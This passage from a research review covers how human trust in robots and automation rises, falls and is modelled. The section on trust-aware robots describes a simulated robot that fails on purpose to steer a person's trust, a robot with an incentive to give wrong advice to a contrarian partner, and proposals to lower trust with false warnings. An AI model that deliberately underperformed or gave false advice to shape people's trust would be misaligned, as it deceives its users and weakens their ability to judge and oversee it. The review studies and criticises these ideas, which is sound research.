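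Yang and colleagues call this asymmetry a negativity bias, but a person who judged reliability by counting successes and failures would show it too. Suppose an aid has been right 15 times out of 20, and she estimates its reliability at 75 per cent. One more success would raise her estimate to 76.2 per cent (16 out of 21), while a failure would lower it to 71.4 per cent (15 out of 21). The failure moves her estimate three times as far, although she gives every trial equal weight. The asymmetry alone therefore does not prove that people judge machines unfairly. But counting cannot fully explain the results, because it predicts that a failure will outweigh a success by more when the aid is more reliable, and Yang and colleagues found no sign that reliability affected the size of the changes in trust.

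The effect of the outcome is harder to defend. When a wrong recommendation led participants to abandon a correct answer, trust fell by 5.0 points, compared with 3.7 when they kept the correct answer, although the aid had made the same mistake. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. But the participants' own choices determined the outcome, and those who gave up a correct answer presumably trusted the aid more at that moment, so their trust had more room to fall. The outcome had no reliable effect after correct recommendations, when trust rose by 1.9 and 1.6 points.

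An operator who forgives harmless errors may discount useful evidence about the system's reliability. If an automated car drifts out of its lane, the driver learns as much about its steering on an empty road as on a busy one, but judging by these results, she would lower her trust less on the empty road.

Alhaji and colleagues measured the asymmetry with the virtual robot, which had to loosen the screws on each battery. A reliable version loosened every screw, while an unreliable version failed on the rusty ones, which increased in number with each battery. Over five batteries, average trust in the reliable robot rose from 5.2 to 6.0 out of 7. Trust in the unreliable robot fell from 5.9 to 2.7, with the last battery ending in a simulated explosion. The researchers concluded that trust fell about twice as fast as it rose, even without the explosion. The scale makes that result more likely,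 because a person who starts above 5 can rise by less than two points but fall by more than four.

The timing of failures also affects trust. Desai and colleagues varied when a robot became less reliable during a run, and asked the people working with it about their trust both during the run and afterwards. Early drops in reliability lowered trust in a way that the ratings at the end did not show. A questionnaire after the run can therefore miss a period when the operator had stopped trusting the robot and, in real work, might have switched it off.

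### The first hours in an automated car

Kraus and colleagues took similar measurements in a driving simulator. In their first experiment, 31 people rode in a self-driving car on a motorway while playing a game on a tablet. They rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. In the group that experienced no malfunction on this drive, trust rose from 4.9 after the practice drives to 5.7 after the last manoeuvre.

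Two kinds of event interrupted the rise in trust. Every participant received one request to take over from the car during the series, after which trust dipped slightly and then recovered with the next stretch of automated driving. For about half of the participants, the car also malfunctioned, gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1, returned to 5.7 after one more manoeuvre and ended at 6.0, which was not reliably different from the other group's.

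When the car asked participants to take over a second time, near the end, trust fell in both groups and was still lower at the last rating. Participants had driven only a short distance by then, so Kraus and colleagues left open whether repeated requests do lasting damage to trust or it needs longer to return.

Their second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether advance information would prevent the dip in trust after a malfunction. Some participants learned that large reflecting surfaces, such as the white side of a lorry, could confuse the car's sensors. They also learned how the car would stop safely, and experienced such a stop while practising. The others heard only that the car had a safe mode. Among participants whose car then malfunctioned, trust fell from 5.6 to 5.1 in the uninformed group before recovering, but only from 5.8 to 5.7 in the informed group. Hearing about the weakness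 did not detectably lower initial trust.

The two groups had only 11 and 12 people. Kraus and colleagues found a significant dip in trust in one group but not in the other, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference. Still, the explanation seems to matter more than the practice, because participants in the first experiment had also experienced a malfunction while practising, without learning its cause, and their trust still dipped when it happened again.

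The results appear to conflict with the hiring experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which trust fell further among people who had heard that the adviser could make errors. But the two warnings differed in content. A general statement that errors occur does not help people recognise one, whereas a driver who has been told about white lorries can recognise the event when she feels the car stop.

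### Repairing trust after a failure

In the driving experiments, trust returned without an apology because the car started working properly again. A designer may want trust to return sooner, before the operator switches the machine off. Researchers have therefore tested apologies, explanations, promises, spoken assurances and facial expressions, often several at once.

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tested such a combination with 30 university students and a four-legged robot that had an arm, a small screen and a speaker. In one task the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. In each task it first succeeded and showed a happy face. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

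Average trust before the first task was 65.3 out of 100. It rose to 76.5 after the robot delivered a brick, fell to 57.0 after the failure and rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44 per cent of the loss. In the counting task, the recovery was 38 per cent. Both gains had barely changed when participants rated their trust again after a pause.

Every participant received the apology, so nobody knows how far trust would have recovered without it. Some of the rise may have come from a few minutes passing, or from answering the same 14 questions again. The answers do fit a social effect. After the failed delivery and the apology, ratings of the robot's friendliness and communication returned to the high 70s, while ratings of its competence reached only the low 60s. Participants seem to have liked the robot again without being convinced that it could do the job, which was reasonable because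 it had only apologised.

Among the five participants with the least favourable attitudes towards robots, average trust fell further after the first apology. Five people are too few to establish a rule, but the average of 44 per cent may conceal opposite reactions.

Combined repairs also make it hard to tell which part helped. Trust in Guo's robot recovered fully after an apology, an explanation and a promise together. Unlike an apology, a promise can later be broken, so a fair test would have to continue until the robot had kept or broken it. Explanations were tested more directly in the experiment on failures to warn of a hazard, where participants regained more of their good opinion of the partner when it had missed the threat than when it had chosen to accept the risk.

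In the second part of their experiment, Alhaji and colleagues tested spoken assurances by having the robot announce "I can" or "I cannot" before it tried each rusty screw. Sixteen people worked with a robot that always succeeded, and another sixteen with one that always failed on rusty screws. Each person heard true announcements in one run and false ones in another. The table gives average trust out of 7.

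| | No announcement | True announcement | False announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 5.8 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Robot fails on rusty screws | 3.3 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

People did not trust a reliable robot more when it announced its successes, and they trusted it less when it wrongly said that it could not do the job. Trust in an unreliable robot rose by 1.6 points when it stated its limits. Alhaji and colleagues conclude that a robot needs to say something only when it predicts that it will fail.

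Part of the gain in trust with true warnings may have come from participants growing used to the unreliable robot's failures. Participants always worked without announcements first, and gave the rating of 3.3 just after the explosion. Trust was also higher in the run with false announcements, although that rise was not statistically significant.

Alhaji and colleagues also suggest that a robot might use false announcements to lower trust that has become too high. This could work once or twice, but a user who catches the robot falsely saying "I cannot" has good reason to ignore it when it later says so truthfully. Lowering her trust in the robot's physical abilities would then also lower her trust in its warnings, which she needs more.

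### Trust that returns and trust that becomes accurate

Researchers usually count an attempt to repair trust as successful if trust ratings go back up. But the ratings should go back up only if someone has fixed the fault.

A driver's car might stop because a white lorry dazzled its sensors. If nobody tells her the reason and she meets no white lorries in the next hour, she may come to trust the car as much as before, even beside a white lorry, though it still has the same weakness. A driver who knew the cause might trust the car fully in most traffic but take the wheel when she saw a white lorry ahead. Her overall trust rating could be lower than the first driver's, or the same. Only separate ratings for driving near white lorries and for driving in other traffic would show that she had learned something.

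Kraus and colleagues asked about trust in the car as a whole. Their uninformed drivers regained trust without learning which conditions to watch for, so their trust cannot have become more specific as it recovered. The informed drivers had that knowledge, but their steady ratings do not show whether they had already allowed for the weakness or had never taken it seriously. The lower trust after the second take-over request may have been more accurate, since the car had needed help twice in one short drive.

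The issue is clearer in Naderi and colleagues' experiment, because the apology contained no evidence that the robot had improved. If the robot was as likely to fail as before, all the trust it regained came from its manner. A participant who had overreacted to a single failure might still have ended up with a more accurate view of the robot's reliability, but she had no way to find out during the experiment.

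True warnings are a better way to make trust accurate. A robot that warns its partner before it fails on rusty screws loosens no more of them than a silent one, but the partner can plan around the failures. The partner might reasonably trust the robot's warnings more while trusting its ability to loosen screws as little as before. Alhaji and colleagues used a single trust rating, which combines the two. Participants also had to let the robot proceed even after it said "I cannot", so the experiment could not show whether the warnings led to better decisions. Desai and colleagues came closer to showing this. Alhaji and colleagues report that when Desai's robot displayed its confidence in its own sensors, people divided control between themselves and the robot more sensibly, although their trust ratings did not change.

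The final ratings in Yang and colleagues' memory experiment offer a rough check on whether experience makes trust more accurate. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70 per cent of the time, 74 at 80 per cent and 82 at 90 per cent, so people had evidently learned to tell a better aid from a worse one. But when the same participants completed the checklist by Jian, Bisantz and Drury minutes later, the averages were 51, 54 and 65, which hardly distinguished the first two aids. How closely trust appears to follow reliability therefore depends on the measure used.

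### What an hour in the laboratory leaves out

The 40 trials of the memory task took participants in the laboratory about nine minutes. Kraus and colleagues' first experiment lasted 75 minutes, the battery task took up to an hour, and the brick-laying sessions took up to two hours. Lee and Moray's experiment was unusual in lasting three days. Most participants were students or university staff, and in Yang and colleagues' experiment their average age was 23.

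Because experimental sessions are short, researchers have to make failures common. Users get constant practice in noticing errors when an aid is wrong three times in ten. An operator whose system fails once a year may go months without a reason to check it, and the main question about complacency is how her monitoring changes in that time. The experiments show how trust changes after people notice a failure, but they provide little evidence about trust after hundreds of days without one, or about how quickly an operator would notice the next failure.

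Participants also received unusually good feedback. In the memory task they learned after every trial whether they had been right, and the robot's mistakes happened in front of them. A plant operator may never learn that an automatic controller wasted a little milk every night. If she misses failures, her trust can keep rising while the system gets worse, and in repeated ratings the rise would look like ordinary learning. Being asked about trust every few minutes may also make people watch more critically than they would at work.

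Self-confidence probably changes more over months than in an afternoon. An operator who leaves the pumps on automatic for a year gets little practice at running them, and her skill may decline before her confidence does. By Lee and Moray's rule, she would take over at the wrong moments even if her trust in the controller were accurate. An experiment that trains and tests people within three days cannot detect this.

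Participants who lose trust in a machine during a laboratory experiment usually have to keep using it until the end, so their trust has time to recover. At work, a driver who dislikes an assistance system can leave it off for good and never experience its later successes. The recovery that Kraus and colleagues observed therefore applies to people who keep using the system. Field studies of systems in service are needed to find out how many people do so and how much they trust the system after a year.

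## Mathematical models of how trust changes

A mathematical model of trust gives a rule for calculating a person's new level of trust from their old level and from what the machine has just done. It can predict how far a particular operator will trust a pump after its next fault, which a curve of average ratings from one experiment cannot do. The same rule can estimate her trust while she works, without asking her to rate it. This is useful because repeated questionnaires interrupt the task, as Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass point out in *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*.

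Hussein and colleagues distinguish offline models, which predict a whole mission from values chosen beforehand, from online models, which also take in data during the mission. They describe Clare's offline model of people supervising several unmanned vehicles, which predicted that lowering the supervisors' initial trust would improve performance because they would intervene more. In an experiment, lowering trust did not change overall performance and led to more errors, which Clare attributed to the extra workload. Performance improved only among frequent video gamers, who worked faster.

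### Past trust, performance and faults

Lee and Moray built their model from ratings in the simulated pasteurisation plant. They began with a regression that predicted trust from the plant's current efficiency and any current fault, but it had no way to represent the lingering effect of a fault. They therefore added terms for the previous trial. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the result as:

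T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust on trial t, P is performance (the plant's output divided by its input) and F is the occurrence of a fault. A₁ and A₂ are the weights on performance and faults, the three φ terms set how much carries over from the previous trial, and a(t) is random variation.

Suppose φ₁ is 0.6, φ₃ is zero, and a fault lowers an operator's trust by 2 points on a ten-point scale in the trial where it occurs. If performance stays the same, her trust will be 1.2 points lower on the next trial than it would have been without the fault, and 0.72 points lower on the one after. Her trust recovers gradually even though the fault lasted only one trial.

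The model is linear, so a fault lowers predicted trust by the same amount on trial 50 as on trial 5, and predictions can fall outside the trust scale. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues add that the model does not explain why its terms should be summed, and that using it in other settings requires new definitions of performance and faults.

Gao and Lee later modelled trust and self-confidence together. Their equation for trust is:

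T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n−1) + s × B(n) + ε(n)

B(n) is the operator's belief about what the automation can do, ε(n) is random variation, and s sets how quickly trust moves towards the belief. A small s gives trust inertia. The operator's self-confidence follows the same equation, but B(n) is then her belief about her own manual skill. Her preference for automation is her trust minus her self-confidence. Suppose her trust is 0.9, her self-confidence stays at 0.75, s is 0.2, and a run of faults cuts her belief in the controller to 0.4. Her trust first falls to 0.80, which is still above her self-confidence, so she keeps the controller on for one more step. It then falls to 0.72, and she takes over. Her choice determines whether she or the controller produces the next result.

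### Trust as a weighted count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust after each task with a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads probability over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two quantities, α and β, set its shape:

- After a success, α rises by wˢ and β stays the same.
- After a failure, β rises by wᶠ and α stays the same.
- Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution, α / (α + β).

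If both weights are 1, this amounts to counting successes and failures. With unequal weights, a failure can count for more than a success. In a simplified example, an operator starts with a = 6 and b = 2, where a and b are the two quantities. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 3 to b.

| Point in the sequence | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| After ten successes | 16 | 2 | 0.89 |
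| After one failure | 16 | 5 | 0.76 |
| After 24 more successes | 40 | 5 | 0.89 |

One failure cancels nearly all the trust that ten successes had built, and the operator needs 24 further successes to return to 0.89.

The model also predicts where trust will settle. If the machine succeeds on a constant share r of tasks, predicted trust approaches:

r × wˢ / (r × wˢ + (1 − r) × wᶠ)

If successes have a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 3, trust in a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time settles at 0.75. If a trust score of 0.75 means that the operator expects three successes in four, she will undertrust this machine however long she uses it. Her trust would settle at 0.90 only if successes and failures had equal weights.

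### When the order of events matters

If the failure in the example had come first, trust would have dropped to 6/11, or 0.55, and ten successes would have brought it back to 16/21. That is the same 0.76 as before, because the model only adds up totals. An early failure causes a larger immediate drop than a late one (0.20 against 0.13), which fits the common finding that early events move trust most. But this difference disappears once the totals are equal, so the model cannot reproduce the behaviour of the entomologists who saw a classifier's errors early and went on distrusting it.

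Because the model adds up totals, its estimate of trust also changes slowly after long use. After 1,000 successes, the operator in the example would have to see 335 failures in a row before her trust fell below 0.5. Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability never changes, and their participants completed 100 trials in about an hour, so this problem could not have appeared in their data.

Discounting old evidence keeps a long run of successes from outweighing recent failures. Suppose the success count a and the failure count b both shrink by a tenth before each new result is added. Three failures in a row then take trust below 0.5, even after 1,000 successes. The order of results also matters. After ten successes and one failure, trust is 0.68 if the failure came last and 0.83 if it came first. The constant inertia in Gao and Lee's equation has a similar effect because it makes older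 beliefs fade.

Both changes give recent events more influence, whereas a lasting first impression gives early events more. For early events to have more influence, current trust has to affect how much the next result counts. If each success added the operator's current trust to a, instead of adding 1, the same trials would end with trust at 0.74 if the failure came last and 0.71 if it came first. The difference is small, but it is in the direction a lasting first impression would produce.

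Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues (2024), in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, propose a stronger version, modelled on a magnet that keeps some of its magnetism after the field around it weakens. In their account, inertia grows the longer a person has held the same level of trust. An operator who has distrusted a system for months would need more than a few successes to change her mind, and one who has trusted it for months would keep trusting it after its first failures. They have not fitted the model to data.

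Others have changed how often the Beta model updates. In *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024) had people guide a robot arm by hand to show it how to move tiles. From these demonstrations the robot learned to score each of the 20 steps in a task, which let it update its trust estimate at every step. A fitted constant in the model sets how strongly trust depends on its own history. However, while the robot was learning each person's trust, that person gave a rating only at the end of a task, so the ratings cannot directly confirm the estimates in between.

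### Inferring trust from what people do

The models described so far estimate trust from the machine's record. Xu and Dudek's OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model) also uses the operator's behaviour. It treats trust as a hidden quantity in a dynamic Bayesian network, which uses probabilities to link each moment to the one before. The machine's present and previous performance and the operator's previous trust affect how likely each level of trust is. Her interventions, and any trust ratings she gives, then serve as evidence. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) lists the inputs as the machine's success or failure, whether the operator intervened, whether she reported a rise or fall in trust, and an occasional trust rating from 0 to 1. Xu and Dudek fitted a separate model to each person.

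In an invented example, an operator is equally likely to have high or low trust in a drone. She takes control on 10 per cent of flights when her trust is high and on 40 per cent when it is low. If she takes control on the next flight, the probability that her trust is low rises from 50 to 80 per cent (0.40 divided by 0.40 + 0.10). If she does not take control, that probability falls to 40 per cent.

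The estimate depends on the assumption that trust explains her interventions. If she leaves a poorly performing drone alone only because she is busy, the calculation counts this as a sign of trust. Occasional ratings help correct such mistakes.

### How accurate the predictions are

Guo and Yang compared their model with OPTIMo and with Lee and Moray's model, using ratings from 39 participants in the drone surveillance experiment by Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues. For each participant, they took the typical range of parameter values from the other 38 and adjusted it to fit the participant's first ten ratings. They then predicted the remaining ratings, updating the model with one new rating every ten trials. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

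| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Beta model | 0.072 |
| Lee and Moray's time-series model | 0.101 |
| OPTIMo | 0.139 |

An error of 0.072 is about 7 points out of 100, which would be small enough to distinguish an operator who trusts a drone from one who doubts it. The ranking is less informative because Guo and Yang, to compare the models on equal terms, let all three use only the machine's performance history. OPTIMo therefore could not use the interventions it was designed to interpret. They also did not test the simplest alternative, predicting that trust stays at the last reported value. That prediction could be quite accurate, because many participants' ratings hardly changed after the early trials.

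The Beta model's accuracy still depends on how often people report their trust. Its error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Lengthening the initial period of constant ratings from 5 to 40 trials helped less, reducing the error from 0.076 to 0.068.

### People who do not fit the average

The average error hides large differences between people. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three groups: "Bayesian decision makers", who adjusted their trust to the drones' performance until it stabilized; "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down; and "disbelievers", who reported low trust throughout. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) reported 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators in a larger sample, and all three groups appeared regardless of how reliable the automation was.

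These groups may partly reflect the method. The sorting used each person's average trust and the size of the model's error, so an oscillator is in part someone the Beta model predicts badly. A different model might predict some of these people well. But some evidence from outside the model supports the groups. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, found that disbelievers were less extroverted and less agreeable than the others and expected less of the robot, while oscillators were more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers.

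Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, grouped people by how they respond to good and bad performance. Their 51 participants supervised a simulated swarm of robots searching for 30 survivors. A wide formation searched faster, and a narrow one detected survivors more reliably. Participants set the width, did subtractions in spare moments, and reported rises or falls in trust in steps of 5 percentage points. The software paused the search if 45 seconds passed without a report. The model for each participant was:

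new trust = A × old trust + B × performance + G

Performance was the recent rate of finding survivors compared with a longer-run rate. The model is "switched" because A, B and G take one set of values when performance is above zero and another when it is below. Further settings apply when trust is near 0 or 100 per cent, to keep it within the scale. The system sampled the search results and the supervisor's chosen width only when a value had changed by more than a threshold. This suits real supervision, in which people and machines exchange messages irregularly.

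Across all participants, trust responded about a fifth more strongly to a given amount of performance below zero than above it. That is a much weaker asymmetry than the threefold difference in Yang and colleagues' memory experiment, though the two studies measured performance very differently. The averages again hid distinct groups:

| Group | Share | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | Trust fades at similar rates in good and bad periods |
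| Pessimistic | 32.6% | Quick to lose trust, slow to gain it |
| Optimistic | 8.2% | Quick to gain trust, slow to lose it |

The shares correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, which makes 49 instead of 51. Oddly, the pessimistic group's model has negative values of B, so better performance lowers predicted trust within both good and bad periods. People in this group may have been reacting to something other than the rate of finding survivors.

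Williams and colleagues fitted the models to each person's first full session and tested them on the second. The largest error for any participant was smaller with individual models than with a single model for everyone, and smaller still with the pessimistic and optimistic group models. The researchers suggest that the individual models had fitted quirks of the first session. However, the largest error among four people will usually be smaller than the largest among 51, whichever model is better. Comparing each model's average error on the same people would be fairer.

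### Robots that act on their estimate of trust

A robot that can estimate trust could use the estimate to decide what to do next. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built such a robot to clear a table that held three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Whenever the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or move the object themselves. The team scored zero if the person intervened, 1 point if the robot moved a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It lost 4 points if the robot dropped the can and 9 if it dropped the glass, but none if it dropped a bottle.

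The robot plans with a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the person's trust. The robot assigns a probability to each trust level from 1 to 7 and revises these probabilities when the person intervenes or doesn't. It then chooses the action with the best expected score over the whole task, taking into account the action's effect on later trust.

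To predict that effect, Chen and colleagues collected ratings and choices from 222 people online. They fitted a separate line for each event, such as a successful lift of the can:

new trust = αₑ × old trust + βₑ + random variation

The subscript e stands for the event. Failures reduced trust more when it was high. A model in which trust affected people's choices fitted slightly better than one without trust (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40). The difference is hardly conclusive, because the trust model had at least three more adjustable parameters.

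In the main experiments, 201 people worked with a robot on video and 20 with a real one. The trust-aware robot moved the bottles first and the glass last. A comparison robot ignored trust and started with the glass, which was worth most. People stopped the trust-aware robot 31 per cent less often for the glass online and 71 per cent less often with the real robot. Its teams also scored significantly higher. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots.

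Both robots always succeeded, so every intervention lost the team points. The experiments show that starting with low-risk objects helps when people doubt a capable robot. A robot that always began with the bottles might have scored just as well, so the results do not show that estimating trust helps.

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that would drop the glass nine times in ten and could also fail on purpose. It reached for the can first to see whether the person would step in. If the person did not, the robot inferred that trust was high and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. This robot averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust. At least with simulated people, more trust is not always better for the team.

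### Gaining trust without deserving it

The deliberate failures brought the person's trust closer to the robot's actual ability with a glass, but gave the person false evidence about its ability with bottles. A robot that aimed to be trusted too much could mislead people without failing. If it were good with bottles and bad with glasses, it could move every bottle perfectly and let the person assume it would handle the glass equally well.

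In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated another way that planning around trust can go wrong. A robot scans buildings for threats and advises a human partner whether to put on heavy protective gear. In one version, a partner with low trust ignores the advice and uses her own judgement. In another, she tends to do the opposite of what the robot recommends, which gives the robot a reason to recommend the wrong action so that she will take the right one. This incentive arose from rewarding the robot only for the mission's result, without anyone programming it to mislead her.

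As a remedy, Guo and colleagues gave the robot a bonus for actions that gained trust, which shrank over the mission. This works in the simulation because simulated trust rises only when the robot's advice proves correct. Real trust can rise for other reasons, as it did when Naderi and colleagues' robot merely apologised, so a planner with the same bonus could learn to apologise often.

Some influence on trust is harmless or useful. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) showed that a robot can exploit people's assumption that its actions reveal its goals. But in their user study, a robot that relied on this assumption communicated more, and people became more involved. Dagdanov and colleagues suggest that a robot might apologise when trust falls after a failure, so that people don't lose more trust than the failure warrants.

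To tell whether a loss of trust is disproportionate or deserved, the robot would have to compare its estimate of the operator's trust with its own reliability. A designer could reward it for matching trust to reliability instead of for raising trust. That is a better goal, but it depends on the robot having an accurate estimate of its own reliability. In a situation its designers did not foresee, the robot may overestimate its reliability, and it would then persuade its operator to drop a justified doubt.

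### A simulated team

These models all describe one person and one system, although the system may contain several robots. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) instead simulates teams in which each human and robot follows its own rules, and team-level results come from their encounters. The simulated humans gain trust when they see robots succeed, lose it when they see robots fail, and also respond to what robots communicate. In the main scenarios, five humans and five robots work for about 33 simulated hours.

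The simulation had no human participants, so it is not based on individual trust histories. Kalluri adjusted the rates at which trust rises and falls to match published results, and took the extra weight given to failures (1.5) from a pooled analysis by Hancock and colleagues. Other values, such as the spread of expertise among workers and how far away a person can see a robot fail, are assumptions with varying support in earlier research. The robots' abilities stay fixed throughout the simulation.

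Kalluri then checked the simulation against the same pooled analysis. Four of eight correlations with trust fell within the published margins of error, including the one for reliability (0.59 against 0.60). The correlations for warmth, expertise, length of experience and amount of collaboration fell outside them. Because Hancock and colleagues' results had also helped to set the model's values, the four matches are weaker support than matches with new data would be.

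Trust ended highest, at 73 out of 100, in the team with the least reliable robots, which succeeded in only 33 per cent of tasks. The team with the most reliable robots ended at 38. Kalluri interprets this as dangerous overtrust in the first team and undertrust in the second. But the first team had started at 70 and the second at 20, which means much of the gap already existed at the start.

The first team's rise in trust is harder to explain. Its robots were 40 per cent reliable, and each failure was supposed to outweigh a success, yet total gains in trust were nearly twice total losses. Kalluri suggests that the larger effect of each failure need not accumulate when people have other ways to regain trust. The result could equally mean that the simulated humans gain trust too easily from sources other than the robots' success. Ratings from real teams over a similar period could decide between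 these explanations.

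## Pooled studies of what shapes trust and reliance

A meta-analysis had combined the results of many studies of trust in robots, so Kalluri could check a simulated team against published correlations. Meta-analyses can show which influences on trust tend to be strong, and how closely people's trust ratings match their behavior.

### How researchers pool results

To pool studies, a researcher converts each study's result to a common measure and averages the results, usually giving more weight to larger studies. Suppose one study of 40 operators finds a correlation of 0.50 between a drone's reliability and trust in it, and another of 160 operators finds 0.20. Weighted by the number of operators, the average is 0.26.

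A correlation of 0.26 is modest. Of 100 operators whose drones are in the more reliable half, about 58 would be in the upper half for trust, compared with 50 if reliability and trust were unrelated. To pool experiments, researchers usually average the standardised difference, which is the gap in average trust between two groups divided by the typical spread within a group. If the difference is 0.71, the average person in the more trusting group reports more trust than about 76 per cent of the other group.

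An average can be precise even when results differ widely between studies. A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how uncertain the average is, while an 80 per cent credibility interval gives the range that should contain four-fifths of the true correlations across settings.

### Robots and automation

In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) collected 29 studies published between 1996 and 2010, of which ten had usable correlations and eleven had usable experimental differences. They sorted the influences on trust into features of the robot, the person and the setting, which included the task and the team. In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, Schaefer and colleagues (2016) extended the work to automation of all kinds, using 63 correlations from 16 studies and 164 experimental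 comparisons from 30 studies.

| Features of | Robots: correlation | Robots: experimental difference | Automation: correlation | Automation: experimental difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| The person | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| The setting | 0.11 | 0.47 | Too few studies | Too few studies |

Features of the machine mattered most in every column, but by very different margins. In experiments on automation, features of the person mattered almost as much. This may be because experimenters can change a person's training or workload, whereas correlational studies often measure stable traits such as personality.

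There is too little evidence on people who work with robots to support a ranking. The experimental figure of −0.02 comes from two studies, which found +0.01 and −0.88. These average −0.02 only if the second study gets about 3 per cent of the weight. Hancock and colleagues warned that they might have found no effect because there were too few studies, and they listed training, self-confidence and workload among the neglected subjects. They also wrote that the confidence interval for the setting's correlation included zero, but their table gives it as 0.02 to 0.20.

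Hancock and colleagues divided the robot's features into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as personality, human likeness and how close the robot was. Performance had a correlation of 0.34 with trust, and attributes only 0.03. In experiments the gap was narrower, at 0.71 for performance and 0.47 for attributes. The experimental figure for performance comes from just two studies, though their results were close (0.71 and 0.74).

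The five correlational studies of performance gave widely different results. After Hancock and colleagues allowed for chance, the correlations still had a standard deviation of about 0.65, on a scale that runs only from −1 to 1. With that much variation, the average of 0.34 is a poor guide to any particular robot. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, a later update, kept the same three categories and identified several more factors that significantly influence trust.

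### The newest analysis changes the order

Meta-analysts then turned to AI. Kaplan and colleagues distinguished chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and algorithms with no body or character. The newest broad analysis is a doctoral thesis by Yu (2025), *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, which pools 592 results from 120 studies. The table gives some of Yu's average correlations with trust, corrected for random error in people's answers.

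| Factor | Correlation with trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability of the AI | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| Attitude towards technology | 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.93 |
| Social influence | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| Quality of the AI's information | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.48 |
| Human likeness | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Perceived benevolence | 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.41 |
| Transparency | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 |
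| Propensity to trust | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.41 |
| Performance | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |

Social influence here means how strongly a person feels that people who matter to her think she should use AI. Social influence and attitude towards technology both rank well above the AI's performance, the reverse of the order Hancock and Schaefer found. Human likeness also ranks above performance, although in 2011 it was among the attributes that had almost no correlation with trust.

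The reversal is less certain than it looks in the table. People usually report their attitude towards technology and their trust in the same questionnaire, so a good mood can raise both scores. The same problem affects perceived ability, which is also so close in meaning to trust that a high correlation between them is unsurprising. In many studies of performance, by contrast, the experimenters set the AI's accuracy. When Yu separated the two designs, performance correlated with trust at 0.36 in correlational studies and 0.15 in experiments. The experimental figure is the better guide to what would happen if an engineer improved the system, because participants' moods can't affect the accuracy that the experimenters set.

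Even so, a correlation of 0.15 is small for performance, which Hancock and colleagues called the largest influence on trust. The difference of 0.71 they found in experiments corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33, more than twice as large. Part of the gap may come from differences between the machines studied, since a user can see a robot drop something but often cannot tell whether an algorithm's recommendation was right. The effect of performance also varies with the setting, since Yu's 80 per cent credibility interval runs from −0.09 to 0.56.

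The ranking of factors also depended on the kind of AI. A favourable attitude towards AI correlated with trust at 0.77 for robots, 0.28 for virtual agents such as chatbots, and 0.12 for algorithms embedded in other software.

Explanations affect trust less than their prominence in AI research might suggest. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) pooled studies of whether people trust AI more when it is explainable and found a correlation of 0.19, somewhat below Yu's figure for transparency. An explanation that reveals a weakness should lower a well-calibrated user's trust. Averaging such cases with those in which an explanation reassures the user would bring the correlation towards zero, even if every explanation had helped users judge the system accurately.

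### Trust ratings are a poor guide to who relies on a machine

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence, the paper's term for reliance. The average correlation between the two across people was "quite low", and Patton and Wickens concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

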